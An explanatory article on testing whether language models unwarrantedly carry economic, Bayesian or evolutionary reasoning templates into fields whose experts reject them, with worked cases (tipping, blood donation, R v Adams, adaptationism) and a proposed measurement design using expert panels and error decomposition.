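# How to detect when language models carry one field's reasoning template into another

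## What does it mean to carry a reasoning template into another field?

People ask large language models questions from every field, from tax law to moral philosophy, and the answers usually include reasons. Economists, biologists, sociologists and historians have each developed their own ways of reasoning, and a model trained on their writing can use any of them. It may therefore answer a question about a moral duty as an economist would, or a question about an old custom as an evolutionary biologist would, even where moral philosophers or historians think the approach mistaken. Such answers may also sound as confident as the model's other answers. Experiments can test both possibilities once the terms are clear.

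A *framework* is a field's general theory of what explains or justifies things. Examples include rational choice, which treats people as choosing the option they expect to serve their goals best, Bayesian updating, which is a rule for revising degrees of belief as evidence arrives, and natural selection. A *reasoning template* is the recurring sequence of steps by which people apply a framework to a question. The *home field* is the field where scholars developed and accept the framework. The *target field* is the field the question belongs to.

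### Why tip a waiter you will never see again?

Suppose a traveller leaves a tip at a restaurant in a city she will never revisit. To explain why, an economist lists the costs and benefits of each of her options and assumes that she takes the best one. If she seems not to, the economist looks for a cost or benefit missing from the list. For a regular customer, the obvious benefit is better service next time, but the traveller won't be back. In *A Modeling Framework for Tipping in the Presence of a Social Norm*, Debo and Snitkovsky (2025) accept that explaining her tip requires motives beyond self-interest, and they add two. The first is concern for how she and the waiter divide her surplus, the amount by which she values the meal above its price. She gives more weight to whichever share is smaller. The second is social pressure, a psychological cost she bears if she tips less than is customary,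 which grows with the shortfall. She then picks the tip that leaves her best off overall. The average tip in one period becomes the customary tip in the next, which lets Debo and Snitkovsky study how the norm changes.

Survey evidence supports the view that self-interest has limits as an explanation for tipping. Azar (2010), in *Tipping Motivations and Behavior in the US and Israel*, analysed the answers of 359 people, most of them students, who could tick any of seven reasons for tipping. In both countries, the two reasons a purely selfish diner might have, getting better service on the next visit and avoiding a scene with the waiter, came last. Azar also cites a 1986 telephone survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, whose respondents guessed, on average, that most people leave $1.28 on a $10 meal at a restaurant they visit often and $1.27 at one they do not expect to visit again. Both surveys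 record what people say about tipping rather than what they leave, but a one-cent difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that people tip to get better service in future.

An evolutionary researcher takes a behaviour that requires some sacrifice and checks whether it could benefit the individual through a known route: helping relatives, trading favours or earning a good reputation. If none applies today, the researcher asks under what ancestral conditions the underlying disposition would have been advantageous. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, work through almost exactly the traveller's case, in which she and the waiter are not kin, they will not meet again, and nobody she knows is watching. They argue that our ancestors could seldom be sure they would never see a stranger again. Being generous to somewho disappears loses a little, whereas being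 mean to someone who stays may forfeit a lifetime of mutual help. Selection should then favour minds that lean towards generosity, and in computer simulations it did, across the vast majority of the losses, benefits and odds of meeting again that the researchers tried. Such simulations show only that the disposition could have evolved this way, and the field has not settled whether it did. Other theorists hold that human generosity could not have evolved without group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups.

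Diners add 15 to 20 percent in the United States but only round up the bill in many European restaurants, and a general tendency towards generosity does not explain the difference. According to Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Tipping* (2020), which quotes a later review by Azar, rich Americans brought the custom home from Europe in the nineteenth century, the American norm rose from 10 percent, and the European habit faded.

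A sociologist starts with such differences. She identifies the norm that holds in a group, asks how members learn it, and explains the act as conformity to the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the sociologist Talcott Parsons's version, in which people absorb norms from infancy until conforming feels right and deviating brings guilt, whatever the consequences. The traveller would then tip because she would be ashamed to leave nothing, even though nobody could punish her. The entry also lists evidence against Parsons. Norms can change fast, adults easily pick up new ones when they join a group, and behaviour often follows what people think others expect more closely than what they themselves think right. A traveller who looks up the local rate in a guidebook fits this evidence better than she fits Parsons's theory.

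Historians may want a different kind of account. *The Red Cap's Gift* (Levinson Wilk, 2015) treats the tip as a way to counter money's tendency to infect human relations. That idea would be hard to restate as a sum of costs and benefits without losing the point.

### When borrowing goes wrong

Scholars borrow frameworks from one another all the time, often with profit. Krasnow and Delton recall how psychologists took from biology the theory of kin selection, which specifies when an animal should pay a cost to help a relative, and tested whether people respond to cues of relatedness. Philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use game theory to describe norms as clusters of expectations that sustain themselves. Borrowing by a language model becomes *unwarranted carry-over* when three conditions hold together:

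1. The model uses the framework unprompted. (The framework it uses when the question names none is its *default framework*.)
2. Most experts in the target field reject the framework for that question.
3. The answer gives no notice that they reject it.

Suppose a user asks a language model a historical question, such as why the state of Washington outlawed tipping in 1909. According to Conversable Economist, critics at the time objected that tipping created a class of servants and was un-American. The model might instead reply that tipping raised the price of a meal and that legislators courted voters who wanted cheaper dinners. That reply would be fair if the user had asked for an economic analysis, and it would be useful transfer if most historians of the period found the explanation sensible. If the reply added that historians mostly explain the law differently, the reader would at least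 know that this was not the usual explanation. The reply counts as unwarranted carry-over only if none of these conditions holds.

The definition rests on the judgement of experts, who can be wrong. Most historians could be mistaken about the law of 1909, for example. But a researcher still can't decide for them what they would reject. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that outsiders already overstep their competence when they work out for themselves which expert to trust, which is a good reason to collect verdicts from people in the field.

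### Trespassing experts

Human experts make a similar mistake. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, describes people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, the chemist and double Nobel laureate, who kept insisting that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer after medical studies had found otherwise.

Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions. An expert has enough of the relevant evidence to answer them responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Outsiders can lack the evidence, the skills or both. Some questions, which he calls hybridized, need resources from several fields, and the tipping question is one of them. Someone who realises she has answered such a question from within a single field has reason to lower her confidence unless she can offer a good defence.

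Ballantyne considers three defences of trespassing and finds that they seldom work. The trespasser may say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as Ballantyne thinks of astrology, but outsiders are poor judges of which fields are bankrupt. She may say that her own field's evidence settles the question, but that makes it hard to explain why the specialists still disagree. He expects the most common defence to be that her skills carry over.

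Schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than their classmates when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth, so a principle can transfer between similar tasks. The evidence for transfer between distant tasks is much weaker, and sometimes people transfer a habit that doesn't fit the new task. Researchers told middle-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 said the problem was easy because he only had to add. Psychologists call this overzealous transfer. It is the closest human parallel to unwarranted carry-over, because the pupils had a working template for word problems and applied it to a question it did not fit.

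Trespassers rarely notice what they are doing. Ballantyne attributes this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly at a task tend to overrate how well they did. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* also explains that checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. People who lack that knowledge therefore can't see what they are missing. Newcomers also have no track record in the field to check their judgment against.

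However, in *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, experts in history, medicine, physics and psychology rated their own ignorance outside their discipline about as novices did. This gives no sign that expertise in one field inflates self-assessment in others, though it does not show whether either group was right. A blog post, *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, objects that the transfer studies are decades old and that broad skills such as statistics may transfer between fields better than Ballantyne allows. For example, a classical pianist who has picked up new styles by ear before has some right to claim that she can play jazz.

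How much of this applies to a language model depends on how the model is trained. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During *training*, developers feed it an enormous body of text. At each step it predicts the next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the one that actually followed more probable. Later, the developers reward replies that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly. What the model learns from economics textbooks and from sociology textbooks is stored in the same weights.

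The comparison with Pauling therefore fails in several ways. A model has no discipline of its own, so "home field" means the framework's home field, not the model's. The model has very likely processed both the sociologist's answer and the economist's, so if it gives the unsuitable one, it may have failed to select the right answer despite having learned it. The Dunning–Kruger explanation depends on missing knowledge, so it gives no reason to expect overconfidence in such a case, and researchers have to measure whether there is any. They can also ask a model thousands of questions from one field, which builds the track record that human trespassers lack.

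The habit may also have a different origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that people who give to beggars, or tip on a foreign trip, often play down their generosity by offering selfish motives for it. A model could then learn economic-sounding explanations from ordinary people's accounts of themselves rather than from economists.

### Two senses of domain depth

Advice to be less confident in unfamiliar fields assumes some way to measure how deep one's knowledge goes. For a language model, "domain depth" can mean either *model competence*, which is how often the model is right in a field, or *field consensus*, which is how far the field's experts agree on a question. One can be high while the other is low because, as Ballantyne notes, a field can contain open questions, and its experts are well placed to recognise them.

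A model might answer a hundred factual questions about research on the evolution of generosity, such as which theory assumes what or what a given simulation left out. It gets 95 right and gives its confidence as 95 percent each time. Asked next whether group selection is needed to explain human generosity, a question that divides theorists, it again gives 95 percent. Its confidence matches its accuracy on the factual questions but doesn't reflect the disagreement. Another model might express doubt about every famous controversy, yet state with full confidence that the average tip in European restaurants in 1895 was 10 percent. Conversable Economist gives the figure as 5 percent. This second model's confidence reflects how much the field disagrees but not the gaps in what the model has learned.

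*Stated confidence* is the level of certainty, in words or numbers, that a model gives with an answer. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives 80 percent confidence on a hundred questions, about eighty of its answers are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that always gives 70 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated overall but has no discrimination. It could be right on 90 percent of physics questions and 50 percent of an equal number of sociology questions, and the average would hide that it was underconfident in physics and overconfident in sociology. Where experts disagree, researchers have no accepted answer to score against, so they have to compare the model's confidence with the spread of expert opinion.

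Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model, beyond what it writes. As the model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers at each layer, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the model's coming answer about tipping will be economic or sociological. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can try *steering*, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If pushing the activations along the probe's direction turned an answer about norms and guilt into one about costs and benefits, that would be evidence that the direction affects which template the model uses.

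## In which fields do experts reject economic, Bayesian or evolutionary reasoning?

To test a language model for unwarranted carry-over, researchers need questions on which experts in the target field have objected on record to the imported reasoning. A scholar of social policy objected to economic reasoning about blood donation, judges objected to Bayesian reasoning in jury trials, and some biologists objected to other biologists' evolutionary reasoning about animals and human customs. The framework also had able defenders in each dispute, and the critics usually accepted it for some purposes.

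### Economics outside the market

The economist Gary Becker applied price theory, the study of how people respond to costs and benefits, to subjects that economists had mostly left to others. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalls that he began to think about crime in the 1960s, when he was late for a student's oral examination and had to choose between paying for a car park and parking illegally on the street. He weighed the chance and size of a fine against the price of the car park, and parked on the street. As he walked to the examination, he realised that the city had probably made a similar calculation when deciding how often to inspect parked cars and how much to fine their owners.

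Becker reasoned about serious crimes in the same way. A would-be thief compares his expected gain from stealing with what he could earn legally, allowing for the likelihood of conviction and the severity of the punishment. A 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine and a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 fine both come to an average penalty of $100, so the state can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more. Becker adds that this saving has a limit, because offenders who enjoy risk are deterred more by a higher chance of conviction than by a harsher sentence.

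This way of thinking also left Becker unable at first to see why theft harms society, since it seems only to move resources from one person to another, usually from richer to poorer. He concluded that the harm lies in the money thieves spend on weapons and the time they spend planning, none of which creates wealth. A moral philosopher would find his puzzle strange, and would more likely start from the wrong done to the owner, which is the same however long the thief planned.

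Becker is just as unsentimental about the family. He argues that people marry when they expect to be better off than they would be single, and divorce when they expect to gain by it. Parents who fear they will need support in old age may try to raise children who would feel guilty about neglecting them. State pensions remove some of that fear and so, he concludes, encourage families to drift apart emotionally.

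Critics deny that people plan ahead and act consistently, especially where crime, addiction or family is concerned. Becker's lecture stresses that his approach does not assume selfishness, since people may value love, duty or spite as well as money. But if any motive can count as a preference, an economist can fit almost any behaviour after the fact, so the approach gains support only from predictions that could have proved false. For example, Becker's theory implied, contrary to a common belief, that rich couples divorce less than poor ones because they have more to lose, and studies in many countries found that they do. To critics who doubt that people reason this way, he replies only that no rival theory is comparably general, which is unlikely to persuade a historian who wants to explain one custom in one place.

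Attitudes can change, too. In the 1950s and 1960s, many people thought it demeaning to describe schooling as an investment in "human capital", as though pupils were machines. Becker hesitated for a long time before using the phrase as a book title. By 1992 he could call the idea uncontroversial and point to thriving groups of rational-choice researchers in sociology, law, history and anthropology.

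Economists often defend such work by describing their subject as a method. The Kent Clark Center, a Chicago institute that polls leading economists, argues in *Economic Thinking is Widely Applicable* that most economic questions involve trade-offs rather than solutions. Asking what a person gives up with each choice makes as much sense for reading a book as for saving money. The essay concedes that other scholars may dismiss this as "economics imperialism", which is close to Ballantyne's charge of epistemic trespassing, but replies that economists often produce novel answers to old questions. A novel answer may still be wrong, so the defence is most convincing where economists have tested their answers against data.

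### Paying donors and fining parents

Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, made the best-known case against putting a price on a gift. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970) he compared Britain, where donors gave blood unpaid, with the United States, where blood banks bought part of their supply. He argued that payment would discourage people who gave out of altruism and attract sellers with a reason to hide their illnesses. He also thought a market in blood would weaken the ties between strangers that unpaid giving expresses. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Gifts and Exchanges* (1972), asked why a market should have this effect, since anyone can still give blood for nothing.

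Later experiments partly supported both sides. Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, offered some Swedish participants 50 kronor, about $7, for becoming donors. Among women, the payment cut the supply of donors by almost half, an effect economists call crowding out. The drop disappeared when participants could give the money to charity, and men showed no significant change. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, studied about 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. Rewards such as T-shirts and gift cards attracted more donors, and more valuable rewards had a larger effect, while the share of people ineligible to give did not rise. However, many of the extra donors had left neighbouring drives that offered no reward.

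The idea that money can backfire comes as much from a study of fines, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which tested the prediction that a penalty reduces the behaviour it penalises. For 20 weeks in 1998, Gneezy and Rustichini counted the parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parent was ten or more minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

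| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled where there was a fine and stayed high after the fine was removed. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues) describes the well-known interpretation that the fine acted as a price, letting parents buy the teacher's extra time.

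Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that an economist of Becker's school could accept. The centres' contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was probably the worst penalty they could expect, and they still knew this after the fine ended. On this account, the parents were calculating throughout, and the prediction failed because it assumed that the fine would change only the cost of being late. Gneezy and Rustichini also think it likely that a very large fine would have kept everyone punctual. Their result therefore counts against a simple economic prediction about small fines, but not against the rational-choice framework.

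### A calculation the jury should not make

In Bayesian updating, a person starts with the odds of a claim, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. When evidence arrives, she multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the 1990s the defence in an English rape trial asked a jury to work through the whole case this way.

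The DNA of the accused, Denis Adams, matched the attacker's. But the victim did not pick him out of a line-up, and a former girlfriend gave him an alibi. The Open University adds that the victim had described a man of 20 to 25, while Adams was 37. Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, report the figures that the jury heard, which combine as follows:

1. The starting odds were 200,000 to 1 against guilt, as if any of about 200,000 men could equally well have been the attacker.
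2. The defence put the chance that an innocent man's DNA would match at 1 in 20 million. If a guilty man's DNA is certain to match, the likelihood ratio is 20 million, and the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of guilt.
3. The victim's failure to identify Adams had a probability of 0.1 if he was guilty and 0.9 if he was innocent. The odds fall to about 11 to 1.
4. The alibi had a probability of 0.25 if he was guilty and 0.5 if he was innocent. The odds fall to about 5.6 to 1, which is an 85 percent probability of guilt.

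The prosecution's figure for the DNA was 1 in 200 million, which would raise the result to 98 percent. The defence suggested the figure might even be 1 in 2 million, which would lower the result to 36 percent.

The jury convicted Adams, and the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial. In *Regina v Adams* (1996), Lord Justice Rose held that jurors should weigh evidence using their common sense and knowledge of the world, without a formula. He added that jurors who broadly agree about a piece of evidence may still choose different numbers for it. One juror might put the probability of the failed identification at 0.2 if Adams was guilty and 0.8 if he was innocent, while another might choose 0.05 and 0.95. Both think the evidence counts heavily in Adams's favour, but the first would arrive at a 93 percent probability of guilt and the second at 72 percent. They could only settle the difference by averaging,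 and the result would represent neither juror's view.

The jury at the retrial also heard the method explained, and it also convicted. This time the court dismissed the appeal, but it called such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment". It ruled that in ordinary cases experts should not encourage jurors to assign numbers to non-scientific evidence, such as an alibi.

The American legal scholar Laurence Tribe had made a fuller case a quarter of a century earlier in *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971), a response to a proposal that experts should guide jurors through Bayes' theorem. In the proposal's main example, someone has stabbed a woman, and a palm print on the knife resembles her boyfriend's. One print in a thousand would resemble his that closely. According to the proposal, a juror who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the boyfriend did it should raise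 that to 99.7 percent after learning of the print. Tribe objected that the calculation omits whatever is hard to quantify. A guilty man might have worn gloves or wiped the knife, and someone might have framed an innocent one. If a guilty boyfriend had a 10 percent chance of leaving no matching print, and an innocent one had a 10 percent chance of being framed, the probability of guilt would drop to 75 percent.

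Multiplying the evidence item by item can also mislead. In another of Tribe's examples, a fifteen-minute robbery happens sometime between 3:00 and 3:30 a.m., and witnesses see the suspect half a mile away at 3:10 and again at 3:20. Either sighting alone makes him look more suspicious because it places him near the crime, but the two together clear him because they leave no fifteen-minute gap.

Tribe's other objections concern what a trial is for, so better statistics would not answer them. Jurors cannot put a number on a man's guilt early in the trial and also suspend judgement until they have heard his defence. A jury that convicts at a 95 percent probability of guilt openly accepts a 1-in-20 risk of punishing an innocent person. Yet Tribe used Bayes' theorem to expose the error about the palm print, and he explains in a footnote that he objects only to its formal use at trial.

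Forensic statisticians reply that people who rely on common sense also make mistakes. Aitken and Taroni describe a town where a rapist must be one of 200 miners. Trace evidence from the crime is found on all the miners and on none of the 19,800 other men, so 199 of the 200 men who carry it are innocent. Because only about 1 percent of the innocent men carry the trace, people may wrongly conclude that a man who carries it is 99 percent likely to be guilty, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Aitken and Taroni would prefer experts to give the jury a likelihood ratio, which shows how strongly the evidence favours one side's account over the other's and leaves the starting odds to the jurors. They admit that jurors and lawyers find such ratios hard to understand.

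The Court of Appeal also resisted likelihood ratios in *Regina v T*, a 2010 case about shoe prints. It told examiners not to call their evaluations "scientific", because jurors would imagine more precision than the field has. According to *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court*, the judges also wanted to limit likelihood ratios to evidence with a firm statistical base. The article argues that they misunderstood the ratio, which is a way of reasoning that an expert can use without a database. *Evidence evaluation* (2011) reports that many forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a position statement on the subject, so not all lawyers agreed with the judges.

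The judges still accepted some uses of probability. In *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, three months after the first ruling on Denis Adams, the Court of Appeal accepted that DNA match figures are highly probative when enough other evidence supports them. Supporters of Bayesian methods also disagree among themselves. Berger (2016), in *Bayes and the Law*, lists over-reliance on the likelihood ratio among the reasons Bayes has had so little effect on legal practice.

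### When is a trait an adaptation?

The best-known critics of evolutionary explanation, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, were evolutionary biologists who regarded natural selection as the most important cause of evolution. Their 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, begins with a church in Venice whose domes rest on round arches, with tapering triangular spaces between the arches. Mosaics fill these spaces so neatly that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them, but setting a dome on round arches always creates such spaces. Gould and Lewontin thought that many biologists make a similar mistake when they divide an animal into separate traits and propose a use for each one. If a proposal fails, these biologists look for another use and seldom consider that the trait might be a side effect or the result of chance.

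One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was an experiment by David Barash, who put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The resident males were most aggressive the first time, towards both the stuffed bird and their own mates. Barash explained that a male has most reason to drive off rivals before the eggs are laid, when he could still end up raising another male's young. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males might simply have recognised the stuffed bird the next time. Barash could have tested this by showing the stuffed bird to other males for the first time after laying.

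Gould and Lewontin had a similar complaint about explanations of human customs. The anthropologist Michael Harner had proposed that the Aztecs sacrificed and ate captives because they were short of protein. Gould and Lewontin objected that this treated a whole religious and political culture as a by-product of the search for meat. If a language model gave Harner's explanation without comment when asked why the Aztecs sacrificed captives, that would be a good candidate for unwarranted carry-over, but a researcher would still have to find out what historians of Mexico think.

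Ernst Mayr, in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), agreed that biologists had told careless stories about adaptation but defended looking for adaptive explanations first. He argued that biologists can test whether a trait serves a particular use but can hardly prove that it arose by chance, so they should turn to chance only after the adaptive explanations have failed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), returned to the example of St Mark's in Venice. He argued that builders can fill the gap between arches and dome in several ways, and that those in Venice chose smooth surfaces that suited mosaics, so a visitor who thinks the surfaces were designed for the mosaics is not so wrong.

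Some of this disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (2001) distinguishes three: that selection shaped most traits, that apparent design is the most important thing for biology to explain, and that biologists should look for adaptations first. Mayr's defence supports only the third, which is advice about method. A biologist could follow that advice and still conclude that many traits are side effects.

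### From objections to test questions

Researchers can use published objections to find test questions, but not to tell how many experts share those objections. Titmuss, Tribe and Gould were prominent, but prominent critics sometimes speak for a minority. Surveys of expert opinion are rarer. In *Whither the Blank Slate?*, Horowitz, Yaworsky and Kickham (2014) asked 155 sociological theorists how plausible they found evolutionary explanations of various human behaviours, and the theorists were divided. A test that assumed sociologists reject such explanations would mark a model wrong for agreeing with many of these theorists.

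Whether experts reject a kind of reasoning also depends on the exact question. Economists have good evidence on whether rewards attract blood donors, but that evidence cannot settle whether a society ought to buy blood. An English court will hear the probability that an innocent man's DNA would match, but the judges in Adams's case did not want jurors to calculate the probability that he was guilty. A single label such as "lawyers reject Bayesian reasoning" would wrongly imply that courts also reject the DNA match probability.

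Researchers should therefore ask every member of a panel from the target field whether the framework suits each question, and keep the full spread of answers. Suppose 19 of 20 historians reject the protein explanation of Aztec sacrifice, while 11 of 20 reject an economic explanation of why dowries declined in some country. A majority rule would give both questions the same label, even though a model's answer would contradict a near-consensus if it gave the protein explanation without comment, and would only favor one side of a live dispute if it gave the economic one.

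The researchers also need to record who sat on the panel and when. Judges and forensic statisticians would probably disagree about using likelihood ratios for shoe prints, and a panel in 1960 might have rejected the idea of human capital, which Becker called uncontroversial in 1992.

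## How could a test tell unwarranted carry-over from ordinary error?

Suppose a language model says that Washington outlawed tipping in 1909 because voters wanted cheaper meals. The model may have given a poor explanation by chance and might give a better one next time. It may have learned something false about the law. Or it may tend to explain laws and customs economically, whether or not historians accept that approach. One answer is not enough to tell which of these happened, so a test needs to compare many of the model's answers with historians' answers.

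### Collecting the answers

The questions should not hint at a framework. "Why did Washington outlaw tipping in 1909?" is suitable, but "What did legislators gain by outlawing tipping?" steers the model toward listing benefits. The model should also answer in its own words, because multiple-choice options would suggest explanations it might not have produced on its own.

Models choose their words partly at random, so researchers have to ask each question many times, in a fresh conversation each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) took at least 30 samples per question in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of how models' errors vary, and found that this gave stable estimates.

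The text a model reads before the question also affects its answer. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) is the closest working precedent for this test. It compared the techniques that language models and human clinicians use in psychotherapy, testing Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. In one version, each model wrote the clinician's next turn in the transcript of a real session. In another, it led the whole session, with a model playing the patient. The models' mix of techniques differed markedly between the two versions because the human clinician's earlier turns influenced what the models wrote next. A model that has just read a page by a historian may likewise imitate the historian, so a test of its default framework should present the question alone.

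### Finding the argument that matters

Next, coders label the framework in each answer. An answer can mention prices without depending on them, so a coder can strike out any remark about prices and check whether the explanation still stands. It would stand in an answer that says critics thought tipping created a class of servants and adds that tips also made meals more expensive. The answer about voters who wanted cheaper dinners rests on an economic template, because no explanation would remain.

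Coders who counted every mention would overcount every type of explanation in the models' answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written replies to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical model-written reply mentioned four themes in 31 words, while the typical human reply mentioned one theme in 12 words. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking models and historians for one main explanation of the same length.

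Even trained people disagree about such labels. Baldo and colleagues asked five licensed psychologists to sort clinicians' turns into ten techniques by purpose. A question that tests a patient's rigid belief, for example, counts as a challenge even though it also requests information. The psychologists' agreement averaged 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed fairly well about requests for information (0.71) but poorly about challenges (0.34). A study of reasoning templates would probably have the same trouble with similar labels, such as "people follow the norm because others expect it" and "people follow the norm because breaking it is costly".

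A model can do the coding more cheaply if researchers check its accuracy on each label. Baldo and colleagues' classifier agreed with the psychologists about as well as the psychologists agreed with one another. But in *When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* (2025), where five models sorted students' questions into types, the best model scored 0.82 on one type and 0.32 on another, and all five scored zero on off-topic questions. An average over all the labels would have hidden these differences. Model judges sometimes agree only weakly with scientists, so experts still have to check the difficult cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes one way to use experts' time well, by asking them about the cases on which several model coders disagree and using their answers to revise the coding rules.

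The coders should not know who wrote what. *Argument Collapse* (2026) took this precaution when it used a model to compare arguments from human-written and machine-written essays. The instructions called the two sets A and B and told the model not to guess which group had written which.

All this coding shows what kind of explanation the reader received. It does not prove how the model reached its conclusion, because the reasons a model gives before an answer can differ from those it gives afterwards.

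### Comparing the model with experts

The historians on the panel first answer the questions themselves, under the same limits as the model, and coders label their answers the same way they label the model's. The historians then rate whether an economic explanation suits each question. They rate second because rating first might influence what they write.

The test needs both, because a model can differ from experts without making a mistake. Baldo and colleagues found that models requested information far more than human clinicians did. The researchers drew no conclusion about whether this was bad therapy, since even expert clinicians can disagree about the right response. Similarly, a model might favour an explanation that most historians accept but few would mention first. The ratings separate that harmless difference from the use of a framework that historians reject.

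A simple measure of carry-over is then the model's rate of using the framework minus the experts' rate, averaged over the questions where few experts (perhaps 20 percent or less) accept the framework. An answer does not count towards the model's rate if it includes the caveat that historians mostly explain the matter differently. The table gives an invented example with a panel of 20 historians and a model that answers each question 30 times.

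| Question | Historians who accept an economic explanation | Historians' answers that rest on one | Model's answers that rest on one | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did Washington outlaw tipping in 1909? | 10% | 5% | 60% | +55 |
| Why did medieval nobles found monasteries? | 15% | 10% | 40% | +30 |
| Why did army officers fight duels? | 20% | 15% | 10% | −5 |
| Why did dowries decline in one country? | 45% | 40% | 90% | +50 |

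The dowry question is excluded because almost half of the historians accept an economic explanation there. On the other three questions, where historians think economic explanations are unsuitable, the model's rate of giving them is on average 27 points higher than the historians' rate.

Subtracting the historians' rate also removes some of the coders' mistakes. If coders tend to label any mention of money as economic, for example, they will do so for both groups.

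An average over three questions would be far too uncertain to publish. With 30 answers, an observed rate of 60 percent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 40 to 75 percent. More answers per question would narrow that range, but with only three questions, one unusual question could still change the average a lot.

The measure does not count ordinary factual mistakes as carry-over. A model that attributes the law to the wrong group of critics has made an error, but it has still given a historian's kind of explanation. An economic answer can count as carry-over even if every date and name is correct. Researchers can also ask the model separately how historians usually explain the law. If it describes the objection to a servant class, it was able to give the better explanation but did not use it in its original answer.

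### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

If a model has a habit of using one template, its poor answers should resemble one another. Hägele and colleagues measure this kind of resemblance by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is variance divided by total error. At 0 the model makes the same error every time, and at 1 all of its error comes from variance.

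Take two invented models that answer the tipping-law question many times. For simplicity, suppose that only a historical explanation is right.

| | Historical | Economic | Evolutionary | Psychological | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

These figures come from writing each answer as a row of four numbers, with a 1 for the kind of explanation it gives and 0 for the others. A wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so the squared distance between them is 2. Both models are wrong 60 percent of the time, so each has a total error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Model A's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), and its squared distance from the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The remaining 0.48 is variance. Model B spreads its wrong answers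 over three kinds of explanation, so its average is closer to the right answer and more of its error is variance.

The two models would get the same accuracy score, but a user who asked each of them many times and kept the most common explanation would get the economic one from Model A and the historical one from Model B. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to graduate-level science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, but the bias didn't change. Carry-over, like bias, should survive such averaging, while chance mistakes should mostly disappear.

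Bias has other causes, however. A model that has learned a false fact about the 1909 law, for example, will repeat it in every sample. The test therefore has to look for the same template across questions that share no facts, such as questions about tipping and monasteries.

Hägele and colleagues asked whether the failures of capable models look more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Their most robust finding, they say, was that errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Even on a single question, answers that took more reasoning than usual had more incoherent errors, though they were about as accurate as the rest. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent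 errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors stayed as incoherent or became more so. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

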